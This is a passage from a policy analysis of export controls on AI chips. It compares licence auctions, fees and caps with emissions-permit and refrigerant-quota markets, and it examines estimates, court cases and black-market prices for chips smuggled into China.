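If the sellers bid, the government avoids Krishna's problem but has very few bidders. If Nvidia and AMD each try to win all 300,000 licences, they push the price to $25,000 and neither makes a profit. If each asks for only 150,000, which they can do without discussing it, they don't compete and both pay the reserve price. Economists call this demand reduction. It is a particular danger in uniform-price auctions, where a large bidder that asks for less lowers the price of everything it wins. McAfee and colleagues looked for it in New Zealand and found no strong evidence that it explained the low bids, but New Zealand had far more than two bidders.

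An auction among buyers would have more bidders than one among sellers. But most of the relevant buyers answer to Beijing, which has already discouraged them from buying H200s and could as easily tell them what to bid. *Auctioning Tariff-Rate Quotas in Agricultural Trade* (2004) offers a partial remedy for coordinated bidding, adapting a method treasuries use to sell government debt to Swiss meat import quotas. The government decides how many licences to sell after it sees the bids, so a group that bids low may get fewer. This suits chips well, because a government that worries about the buyers loses little by selling less than the full cap.

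Countries could also bid for licences under a worldwide cap like the Diffusion Rule's. A large country such as India could then buy more than a small one, but it would have to outbid the Gulf states. Washington would give up some bargaining power, since it could no longer offer chips as a favour to a government that could buy the licences.

### What a licence covers, and how bidders pay

New Zealand's units of $2,000 would be a poor measure of compute, because a fixed sum buys more computing every year. Lots measured in TPP would each keep the same computing power. One lot of a million TPP would cover about 63 H200s. A developer that wants to link 10,000 H200s would need 158 lots and might have little use for only 60, so the auction should accept all-or-nothing bids for a package of lots. The auction would also need a separate limit on memory bandwidth.

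A limit on each holder keeps one firm from cornering the licences, but it can remove competition from the auction. With 300,000 licences, a limit of 75,000 each and only four approved buyers, every buyer would take its maximum at the reserve price. Ten approved buyers could take 750,000 between them, so they would have to bid against each other.

Resale makes licences more valuable, as Parker noted, because a firm that misjudges its needs can sell what it doesn't use. If chip licences could be resold, officials would have to screen each new holder as carefully as the first. Until late 1987 New Zealand made importers put every transfer through a government agency, and the market grew after that requirement ended. For chips, the need for screening probably justifies slower trading. New Zealand also dropped the expiry date on its licences after 1988. Chip licences with no expiry date would let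 a buyer save up several years' worth and import all the chips at once, a surge that a security cap is meant to prevent.

Payment up front rules out default, but it makes bidders carry the political risk. If a usable licence is worth $25,000 and there is an even chance that Beijing will block the chips, a cautious firm will pay no more than $12,500. Payment on delivery removes that risk, but it lets a firm bid high and walk away if prices fall. A deposit of perhaps a fifth of the bid, with the balance due when the chips ship, would mostly solve both problems. The government should also state before the sale when it may cancel a licence and what it will refund. Otherwise, officials who discover a military user may hesitate to cancel the licence because they would have to return the money.

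Auctioning export licences in the United States would face the legal objections that Nvidia raised to the 15% payment. An auction looks even more like a charge on exports than a duty at the border does. So Congress would at least have to change the statute that restricts licence fees, and the constitutional ban on export taxes would still apply.

### The dangerous high bidder

Auctions allot goods to whoever will pay most. That works for imported shirts, which do no more harm in one importer's hands than in another's, but the harm a chip does depends on who buys it. Suppose a shopping company values a chip at $30,000 more than it costs and would do $2,000 of expected harm with it. A laboratory that works for the army values the chip at $40,000 more than it costs and would do $60,000 of expected harm. The laboratory would win the auction, causing a net loss of $20,000, whereas selling to the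 shopping company would yield a net benefit of $28,000.

A licence fee has the same flaw, since it also admits anyone who pays. The flaw is worse in an auction because the supply is limited, so any chips the laboratory wins are unavailable to safer buyers. Military programmes and state-backed developers may also not need to earn back what they spend, so it is plausible that higher bidders would tend to cause more harm, although nobody has measured this for chips.

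Officials could subtract their estimate of the harm from each bid, which would put the shopping company ahead by 28 to −20. But they rarely know the harm that precisely, so a cruder version is more practical. They could exclude the worst buyers before the auction and hold separate auctions, with separate caps, for low-risk and higher-risk firms.

Screening works against buyers whom officials can identify, such as companies on the Pentagon's list. It is much less effective against front companies, or when an honest buyer's government later demands access. An auction magnifies screening mistakes. Suppose 100 approved firms want one lot each, there are ten lots, and one of the firms is a front for the army. In a lottery the front would get 1% of the chips on average, but in an auction it would get 10% if it could outbid everyone else.

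An unusually high bid might expose a front company, but New Zealand's car auction suggests that officials would face many false alarms. The highest bidders there were mostly small traders and private individuals, who offered up to a third more than BMW because they wanted only a few units and could afford to overpay. A small company that outbids Alibaba for 50 chips may be overpaying for the same reason.

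Approval also covers only the licence holder, not everyone who later uses the chips, and commercial auctions of computing time could widen that gap. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes plans for such auctions by Auctionomics, the company of auction economist Paul Milgrom, and the exchange operator OneChronos. Bidders would state what they need, such as an unbroken stretch of time on Nvidia's B200 chips or more hours on older H100s, and the auction would match them with data centres. Whereas a licence auction would sell permission to acquire chips, this one would sell time on existing chips, and it is meant to expand the market rather than limit it. The prices bidders pay for an hour of compute could help officials set reserve prices. But every buyer could also resell its hours, so a firm that passed the screening could sell to one that had failed, unless the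 exchange checked who was bidding.

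## What do emissions permits and refrigerant quotas show?

Since the 1990s governments have capped several kinds of pollution by issuing a fixed number of permits that companies can trade. They have also capped refrigerant gases, which are almost as easy to smuggle as chips. Most of these schemes have run for a decade or more, so their faults are easier to see than those of the American chip caps.

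### How cap-and-trade works

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions for the year and issues permits that add up to the limit, usually one per tonne. It gives the permits away or auctions them. Each company measures what it emits and hands in that many permits at the end of the year, or pays a fine. A company that has cut its emissions can sell its spare permits or, in most schemes, save them for later years.

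Trading permits moves emissions cuts to wherever they are cheapest. Suppose two power stations each emit 100,000 tonnes and each receive 80,000 permits. Cutting a tonne costs €20 at the first and €60 at the second. Without trading, each station cuts 20,000 tonnes, at a total cost of €1.6 million. With trading, the first cuts 40,000 tonnes and sells 20,000 permits to the second for somewhere between €20 and €60 each. Total emissions fall by the same amount, but the cuts cost €0.8 million.

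Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, explain that if trading is easy, who first owns the permits doesn't affect who ends up using them. The choice between giving permits away and auctioning them therefore changes who gets the money but not where emissions are cut.

### Europe's carbon market

The European Union started its Emissions Trading System in 2005 with a three-year trial. National governments gave away nearly all the permits, without reliable records of what most factories and power stations had emitted. The first full emissions figures came out in spring 2006. *Emissions trading scheme flawed allocation process exposed* (EWEA, 2007), from the European wind industry's association, reports 1,829.5 million permits a year in 21 countries, compared with about 1,785.3 million tonnes of recorded emissions.

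That 2.4% surplus was enough to crash the market. The price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May, according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). Companies could not save trial permits for use after 2007, so the price fell almost to zero that year.

*Over-allocation or abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2008) found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the permits issued. Governments had probably issued too many permits, but the surplus alone does not prove it, because companies may also have cut emissions while permits were expensive. The paper tried to separate the two causes. An unused chip quota could likewise mean that the quota was too large or that companies had cut their use of chips.

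Free permits also brought power companies large profits. A coal-fired power station emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide, and so uses roughly one permit, for each megawatt-hour of electricity. If the company could have sold that permit for €20, it has reason to raise its electricity price even though it got the permit free. Economists studying Germany and the Netherlands estimated that companies passed on 60% to 100% of the permit price. Since 2013 most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits at auction.

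Criminals also used permits to steal value-added tax (VAT). A trader could buy €1.5 million of permits from another EU country without paying VAT, sell them at home with 20% added, and disappear with the €300,000 owed to the tax office. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the losses at about €5 billion over 18 months in 2008 and 2009. Governments stopped most of this by exempting permits from the tax or making the buyer pay it directly. Permits attracted this fraud because they were valuable, changed hands in seconds and needed no transport, all of which would also be true of tradable chip licences.

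The recession that began in 2008 cut emissions while the cap hardly changed. By 2013 companies held about 2 billion spare permits, more than a year's worth, and the price was often below €5. The EU responded with a reserve that began operating in 2019. If more than 1,096 million permits are in circulation, the reserve takes in 24% of them over the following year by reducing auctions. If fewer than 400 million are in circulation, it releases 100 million. Rules agreed in 2023 also cancel any permits in the reserve beyond the first 400 million.

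The permit price passed €100 in February 2023 and ranged from about €60 to €90 in 2025. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme were about half their 2005 level. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to that fall.

### The sulphur dioxide market and its collapse

The United States had started its own permit market ten years earlier to cut acid rain caused by sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. It covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and about 3,200 units from 2000. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Power companies got their permits free. Instruments in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and nearly every company complied. The fine for each ton emitted without a permit was $2,000, several times the usual permit price.

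Emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, although coal-fired generation rose by 25%. Schmalensee and Stavins report that trading cost at least 15% less than conventional rules would have, and perhaps as much as 90% less. The range is wide because researchers compared the scheme with different alternatives, such as making every power station install the same equipment. About a third of the early reduction in emissions came from railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the scheme and made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

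The scheme's main benefit, also a surprise, was the many lives saved by cleaner air. Lakes and forests recovered slowly. Later estimates put the annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, so the original cap was much too loose. The law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency tighten it, so in 2005 the agency tried to do so under a different part of the law. Power stations in many eastern states would have had to hand in three permits per ton instead of one, and the permit price climbed above $1,200.

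North Carolina and others sued, arguing that unlimited trading between states conflicted with each state's duty not to pollute its neighbours, since a power station upwind could buy permits and keep emitting. On 11 July 2008 a federal court agreed and struck down the new rule. The permit price fell from $315 to $115 that day. The agency later gave each state its own limit and allowed little trading between them, so the old national permits had hardly any use and sold for $0.56 at the 2012 auction.

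Companies that had saved permits lost most of the permits' value without doing anything wrong. Bidders for multi-year chip licences would allow for the same risk.

### Price floors and ceilings in use

California and a group of north-eastern states have tried to prevent such swings with price collars, which set a floor and a ceiling on the permit price.

California has auctioned carbon permits since 2012. It will not sell any below a minimum price, which rises each year by 5% plus inflation and reached about $26 in 2025. Companies can also buy as many permits as they need from the state at a ceiling price, which was about $95 that year. The minimum price had its first serious test in May 2016, when lawsuits and doubts about the scheme's future reduced demand and only about a tenth of the permits on offer sold. The auction price stayed at the minimum of $12.73, and the state held back the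 unsold permits until demand recovered.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, the north-eastern scheme, covers power stations and has auctioned nearly all its permits from the start. Its first cap was far too loose, and by 2009 emissions were about a third below it, largely because cheap natural gas was replacing coal and oil. From 2010 to 2012 the auctions cleared at the minimum price of just under $2. Without that minimum the permits would have been almost worthless, as Europe's were in 2007. The states cut the cap by 45% in 2014.

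The north-eastern scheme also has a reserve of extra permits, which go on sale if the price reaches a set level. Unlike sales at California's price ceiling, the reserve is limited. In March 2024 buyers took the whole year's reserve at $16, and by September the permit price was almost $26. The choice between these designs depends on whether officials would rather let the price or the quantity go past the limit. California can promise unlimited sales because one year's extra carbon does little damage. A scheme for chips would need an absolute limit like the north-eastern one.

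### CFCs: a cap, a tax and a black market

CFCs were once the standard gases in refrigerators and car air conditioners. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The United States capped supply and gave existing producers and importers tradable allowances. In 1990 it also began to tax CFCs, partly to recover the profits that scarcity would bring those companies. The tax on CFC-12, the gas used in cars, rose from about $3 a kilogram in 1990 to nearly $12 in 1995. At the end of 1995 almost all new production stopped.

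Millions of American cars still needed CFC-12. Russia was still making CFCs, and poorer countries had later phase-out deadlines, so CFCs stayed cheap abroad. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group, cites an estimate by US authorities that smugglers brought in 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in 1994 and 1995. At the tax rates of those years, the US Treasury lost roughly $70 million to $180 million. In Miami, CFC smuggling was second only to drug smuggling, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine.

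Illegal traders could disguise new CFCs as recycled gas, which the rules treated more leniently. In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, although Russian factories had little reason to recover old gas while they were making new. Shipments officially passing through Britain to Latin America ended up in the United States. The Independent reported a similar case in which the Commission had allowed Britain to import 500 tonnes from Russia in a year, but trade statistics recorded 3,800 tonnes in the first six months. Companies that made CFC substitutes noticed the difference and told the authorities.

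Estimates of worldwide smuggling in the mid-1990s range from 20,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. The lower figure is from EIA's *Unfinished Business*. The higher figure, equal to a fifth of legal trade, is from *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* by the European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), which represents refrigerant producers.

Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* quotes the researcher Duncan Brack, who pointed out in 1996 that the price of CFC-12 had risen twelvefold in the United States but only three- to fourfold in Europe, even though Europe had phased it out a year earlier. Brack took this as a sign that illegal gas was flooding Europe. But the American price also included the tax, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in scarcity.

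The countries in the Montreal Protocol did not agree to license trade in ozone-depleting substances until 1997, two years after the United States set up a task force against smuggling them.

### Europe's quotas on HFCs

HFCs replaced CFCs in most equipment. They do not deplete the ozone layer, but many warm the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The EU has capped its supply of HFCs since 2015 and measures the quota by warming effect, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of R404A, a gas common in supermarket freezers, uses 3,922 tonnes of quota.

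In 2018 the EU's refrigerant quota fell to 63% of its original level. Shops and garages could not quickly replace equipment designed for particular gases, so they kept buying those gases. According to EIA's *Europe's most chilling crime*, prices reached 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. They have since risen further. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that by 2025 distributors were paying roughly 10 to 15 times what they paid in 2014, while the same gases stayed cheap outside the EU.

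The Commission says the quota works despite smuggling, because high prices push companies towards cleaner gases. Figures for 2025 support this. *European HFC phase-out remains on track* (Everitt, 2026) reports that legal HFC sales were 2% below the limit. Measured by warming effect, the total supply of HFCs and similar gases had fallen by 53% since 2015. Between 2024 and 2025 it fell by 12% on that measure but hardly changed in weight, so buyers were moving to gases that do less harm per kilogram. The quota steered their choices because it is set in units of warming effect. A chip quota set in TPP would also steer buyers' choices, but TPP tracks the danger from a chip less closely than warming effect tracks the harm from a gas.

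#### How much is illegal?

Estimates of illegal HFC imports into the EU in 2018 differ by about a factor of two. EIA's *Criminal trade in climate-harming HFC refrigerants flourishes in EU* put them at up to 16.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 16% of the quota. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020), using trade data collected by the consultancy Oxera, put them at up to 34 million tonnes, or 33%. Everitt gives a range of 20% to 40% of the legal market but doesn't say who made the estimate.

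The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) rejected EIA's figure. EIA had used earlier years' data and assumed that European factories produced 49.6 million tonnes, when they had produced 35.3 million. With this and other corrections, companies' reported sales came to 100.2 million tonnes instead of EIA's 117.4 million, and the apparent excess over the quota disappeared.

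That correction covers only gas that importers declared. Smuggled gas is usually estimated by comparing Chinese records of exports to the EU with European records of imports from China. The Commission found a large gap between them in 2016 and 2018 but none in 2017. In 2016 the quota hardly affected prices, so few people had a reason to smuggle, and the Commission suspected that the Chinese data were unreliable. It accepted that smuggling was happening but said nobody could measure it with the data available.

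EFCTC, EIA and the Commission all have an interest in how large the black market is thought to be, because EFCTC's members lose sales to smugglers, EIA campaigns against HFCs, and the Commission runs the quota. But a survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen, which did not depend on trade records, also suggested a large black market. In 2019 it found that about 25% of the R134a, a common gas for car air conditioners, was illegal. The survey covered one gas in one region, so it does not establish the size of the black market across Europe.

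Low prices can expose individual sellers who evade a quota. In spring and summer 2025, quota sold for about €16 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, which adds about €63 to the cost of a kilogram of R404A. Italian traders offered the gas to EIA's undercover investigators for an average of €38 a kilogram. A seller who had bought quota would lose money at that price, and one who had received quota free would earn more by reselling it.

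#### Who gets the rent?

Companies with a record of past sales received most of the HFC quota free. From 2026 they pay €3 a tonne, according to EFCTC's *F-Gas Regulation*. If quota is still worth €16 a tonne, the holders keep €13, or about €560 million a year on a total of 43 million tonnes. An auction could recover most of that.

The rent also attracted new companies. The EU reserved some quota for newcomers, and Poland had more than five times as many new holders in 2018 as in 2016. Some were genuine traders, but an applicant could also multiply its share by registering several firms. Since 2024 a new applicant has needed three years' experience in the trade, and only one company can register at each address. Such rules would also hinder the shell companies that Carnegie feared under the Diffusion Rule.

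#### New rules and enforcement

The 2024 rules sharply raised the penalties. Each member country must set a maximum fine of at least five times the market value of the gas, or eight times for a repeat offence within five years. A company that exceeds its quota loses twice the excess from its next allotment. Customs officers are also supposed to check an importer's remaining quota electronically as each shipment arrives. As of February 2026, EIA thought Belgium might be the only country to have connected its customs system to do this.

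Police and customs seized about 670 tonnes of gas in 2024, up from 250 in 2023. In September 2026 EFCTC (2026) projected more than 900 tonnes for the year. These amounts are small compared with the likely illegal trade. Companies bought about 47,400 tonnes of HFCs and similar gases for refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps in 2025. If the illegal market is 20% to 40% of that size, officers intercepted perhaps 4% to 7% of the illegal gas in 2024.

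Smugglers have little trouble finding buyers. Reporters for Journalismfund Europe's *The Online Market for Super-Pollutant Gases* (November 2026) posed as customers and contacted 65 companies on two Chinese trading sites. About 80% of those that replied were willing to sell disposable cylinders, which are illegal in the EU. Smugglers also declare gas as in transit to another country, then unload it inside the EU. Most member countries don't legally require sellers to prove that gas already past the border came in under quota. Germany has required such proof since 2021.

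The quota will fall from about 43 million tonnes to 22 million in 2027. EIA expects prices and smuggling to rise unless demand falls too. It credits a 2022 ban on some HFCs in new supermarket cooling systems with holding down demand.

### What carries over to chips

Emissions permits for power stations are easier to enforce than refrigerant quotas because a power station stays in one place and its owner must account for a whole year's emissions. An importer of HFC refrigerants accounts for each cylinder only once, at the border, and the gas can then go anywhere. American chip controls have mostly worked like the refrigerant quota, with a check at export and few ways to follow the chip afterwards. A large data centre is more like a power station because it cannot easily move and its operator already records chip-hours. A government could therefore enforce a cap on computing in data centres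 it can inspect more reliably than a cap on chips shipped abroad, which would help a tradable permit scheme for domestic developers.

Baselines are a weak point in either design. European governments set the first carbon caps with poor data, supplied largely by companies that wanted more permits. Importers stockpiled HFCs in 2014, the year before the quota began. Stockpiled chips would undermine a cap more than stockpiled gas does, because gas is soon used up and chips work for years. A government that plans to allot quotas by past purchases should use figures from before it announced the plan, and it should count the chips buyers already have.

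Saved allowances can also make a cap looser than it looks. Companies that import air conditioners pre-filled with HFCs need authorisations from quota holders. Everitt reports that these importers' unused authorisations cover more than four times the HFCs imported in such equipment in 2025. A tighter limit on new authorisations will take years to affect them.

Giving permits away wins political support. Power companies would have fought an auction of sulphur permits in 1990, and free permits let Congress satisfy regions that expected to lose. The EU's experience suggests that a government can start with free permits and move to auctions later, although power companies profited from the free permits for eight years first. A chip cap that left the rent with Nvidia and AMD would face less opposition from them than an auction would.

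The HFC quota also shows the risk of sudden cuts when buyers have no quick substitute. A gradual timetable gives buyers time to change their equipment, but a government that fears a rival's computing power may not want to wait. It can narrow the price gap by allowing a legal alternative, such as weaker chips or supervised rentals. That takes business from smugglers but also gives the rival more compute. The 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 probably had both effects.

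### Where the comparison with carbon fails

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm to the climate whether it comes from a hospital or a steelworks, so regulators can let anyone buy a carbon permit and need to track only total emissions. But trading chip licences has the same flaw as auctioning them, because the licences can end up with the most dangerous user without anyone breaking the cap.

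Sulphur dioxide lies between these cases, because the harm depends on who lives downwind. Early critics feared that trading would concentrate pollution in a few places. Schmalensee and Stavins report that it did not produce serious hot spots, but the court that struck down the 2005 rule still objected to trading that ignored where the pollution went. With compute, concentration could be a danger in itself. Suppose ten companies each have licences for 1,000 chips. Each would need more than a year for a training run of 10^25 operations. If one company buys the other nine companies' licences, it can finish the run in 39 days, with no change in the total number of chips.

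Officials could allow trading only within groups of similar users, just as American regulators eventually restricted permit trading to groups of states. They could also set exchange rates, so that a higher-risk user needs five licences per chip and a safer one needs one. At $4,000 a licence, the higher-risk user would pay $20,000 a chip and the safer one $4,000. Economists have suggested a similar rule for sulphur, under which a power station would need more permits per ton where its pollution does more harm.

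But with exchange rates, being classed as safe would be worth $16,000 a chip, so firms would work to get that label. The refrigerant trade already has this problem. R449A needs only 36% as much quota as R404A, and laboratories in Poland have found R404A in cylinders labelled R449A. Laboratories can test the gas in a cylinder, but officials have no comparable test for what a company will do with a chip next year.

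## Which instrument leaks most?

A trader who buys a chip for $10,000 in an open market and sells it for $40,000 in a restricted one makes $30,000 before smuggling costs, but risks getting caught. Bans, caps and charges all create such a price gap. They differ in how the gap changes when demand grows, and in whether smuggled chips add to legal sales or replace them.

### The smuggler's sum

Smuggling one more chip pays when

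g > c + qL

where g is the price gap between the two markets, c is the cost of moving the chip, q is the chance that officials catch the trader, and L is what the trader then loses, including the sale and any fine. If c is $2,000, q is 5% and L is $60,000, smuggling pays once the gap exceeds $5,000. The easiest routes fill up first and large orders attract attention, so suppose that every further 1,000 chips add $200 to that figure.

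In the earlier example with many competing sellers, a chip costs $10,000 and foreign demand is P = 50 − 0.05Q. The table compares a ban, a cap of 300,000 chips and a fee of $25,000 per chip, then repeats the comparison with buyers willing to pay $20,000 more per chip.

| Rule | Price gap before any smuggling | Chips smuggled | Total chips reaching buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $40,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
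| Cap of 300,000 | $25,000 | 80,000 | 380,000 |
| Fee of $25,000 | $25,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| *After demand rises:* | | | |
| Ban | $60,000 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| Cap of 300,000 | $45,000 | 160,000 | 460,000 |
| Fee of $25,000 | $25,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 |

The ban causes the most smuggling but still leaves buyers with the fewest chips. The cap and the fee start with the same gap. When demand rises, the cap's gap nearly doubles and so does the smuggling, because buyers have no other way to get more chips. Under the fee, they can always buy legally at $35,000, so no smuggler can charge more than that. But 700,000 chips then reach buyers, most of them legally. A government that judged its policy only by the amount of smuggling would prefer the fee, even if its purpose was to limit a rival's computing power.

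A small charge may cause no smuggling. With competing sellers, a 25% revenue share raises the price to about $13,300, and the $3,300 increase does not cover the smuggler's costs.

The fee limits the gap only for customers who can buy legally. If officials refuse to sell to a military laboratory at any price, that laboratory faces a ban whatever rule applies to everyone else. It may still find smuggled chips cheaper under a fee than under a complete ban, since other buyers will not pay smugglers more than the legal price.

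Bhagwati and Hansen (1973), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling*, showed that smuggling harms a country that taxes imports when smuggled and legal goods sell side by side. Many economists had assumed that it helped by undoing part of a harmful tariff. But buyers still pay the full taxed price, while smugglers use up resources on roundabout routes. In the example, the treasury loses $2.5 billion in fees on the 100,000 smuggled chips. Smugglers keep $1 billion of that as profit and spend the other $1.5 billion on costs and penalties. The country can gain only if smuggling drives out legal imports altogether, because the price then falls.

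For a government that restricts chips for security, that fall in price would be a policy failure. Smuggling alongside legal sales is also a problem, even when the total stays at 300,000, because a third of the chips then go to unscreened buyers.

### Do higher charges lead to more evasion?

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measured how evasion responds to the tax rate by comparing Hong Kong's records of its exports to China with China's records of the same imports, product by product, in the late 1990s. For each extra percentage point of Chinese import tax, the gap between the two records widened by about 3%. The gap was also wider when a closely related product carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers relabelled goods as well as understating their value.

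If chips followed the same pattern, a 25% charge would lead importers to declare less than half the true value. That is unlikely for a large, audited company such as Nvidia, whose chips a laboratory can identify, but more plausible for small traders.

Trade records may also reveal chip smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In Fisman and Wei's data, the importing side had the lower figure because importers were evading tax. Here the exporting side has the lower figure, which would make sense if exporters were concealing shipments. However, importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries often record where they went first, so Malaysian servers that passed through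 Singapore could account for part of the gap.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It combines two calculations to put the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

1. **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Indictments and news investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to roughly 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI reduced this figure, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up for cases that nobody noticed, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips come to light but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. The median was 530,000.
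2. **Chips on sale in China.** Reporters had found dozens of sellers. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for how much each sold in a year (from about 200 chips to 12,000). It added something for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median was 700,000.

The detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two of the listed cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents.

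Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

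Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Epoch AI counts the servers in the Super Micro case as 141,000 H100-equivalents, and they would need more than 100 megawatts. As a rough conversion at that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would run up to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, above the top of Epoch AI's range. The SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

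If 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, they would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is close to right only as a share of the world's compute.

### Cases in court and testimony in Congress

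In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. The indictment alleges that defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, but explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Thailand, where the servers reportedly went, has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, so a little-known company there had no obvious way to use them all. In Singapore, the head of the cloud company Aperia has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. In a smaller American case that ended in a plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

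The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to establish what happened even when investigators know whom to ask. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. But two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all its chips are where they should be, the total for Epoch AI's list of alleged cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000.

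In most of the cases, a company with no clear need for so many chips orders them in a country where they are legal, and the chips are then sent on to China. A limit on exports to China cannot stop this by itself, because the first sale is to another country.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had earlier said there was no evidence of diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he replied "it was not a lie", because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

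The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The claim about sales concerns what Nvidia believed, and a seller that earns the same on a diverted chip as on any other has little commercial reason to look closely at its customers, though the threat of prosecution does give it a reason.

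### What black-market prices show

The best-documented price is for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model that no licence allows into China. In June, *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the price had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan (roughly $600,000). By early November it was $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

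With a fivefold markup, a trader who loses only the goods when caught can break even, before other costs, if one server in five gets through. Heavier fines do not help much against a shell company with no assets, so officials would have to catch a large majority of shipments or prosecute the people responsible.

Yet the high price is also a sign that smuggling had become difficult. If it were easy, more traders would enter and drive the price down towards the American one. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of a five-year-old A100 server tripled to as much as $82,000 by June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a freeze by Chinese customs. Growing demand for AI would also have raised prices, so the increase alone does not show whether more or fewer chips were getting through.

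### Did licensed H200 sales reduce smuggling?

Legal sales of a chip should lower its black-market price, and so the reward for smuggling it. Events in the summer of 2025 offer a little support for this. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, while the United States was blocking sales of the weaker H20. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted that block, although Beijing then restricted the H20 too.

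The H200 licences have not provided a real test. Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under them, around a twentieth of the number American officials had approved. That is too few to satisfy much demand. Even plentiful H200s would replace only some of the smuggled chips, because roughly half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster.

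Licensed sales could also make smuggling harder to detect. While the United States banned all H200 exports to China, finding one in a Chinese data centre was evidence of a crime. Once some are legal, investigators need serial numbers to tell a licensed chip from a smuggled one.

To measure the effect, researchers would need monthly prices for H200 and B300 servers in China and abroad, along with the number of licensed chips delivered each month. If licensed sales displace smuggling, the markup on H200s should fall after a large delivery relative to the markup on B300s, which no licence covers. Changes in demand or policing that affect both models would largely cancel out. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong could provide such a test if Beijing admitted them all at once. Seizure records would also help, but only alongside data on enforcement effort, because a crackdown can increase seizures while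 smuggling falls.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also obtained a great deal of restricted computing power without smuggling. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). He gave the example of a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, whose customer logs in from Shenzhen.

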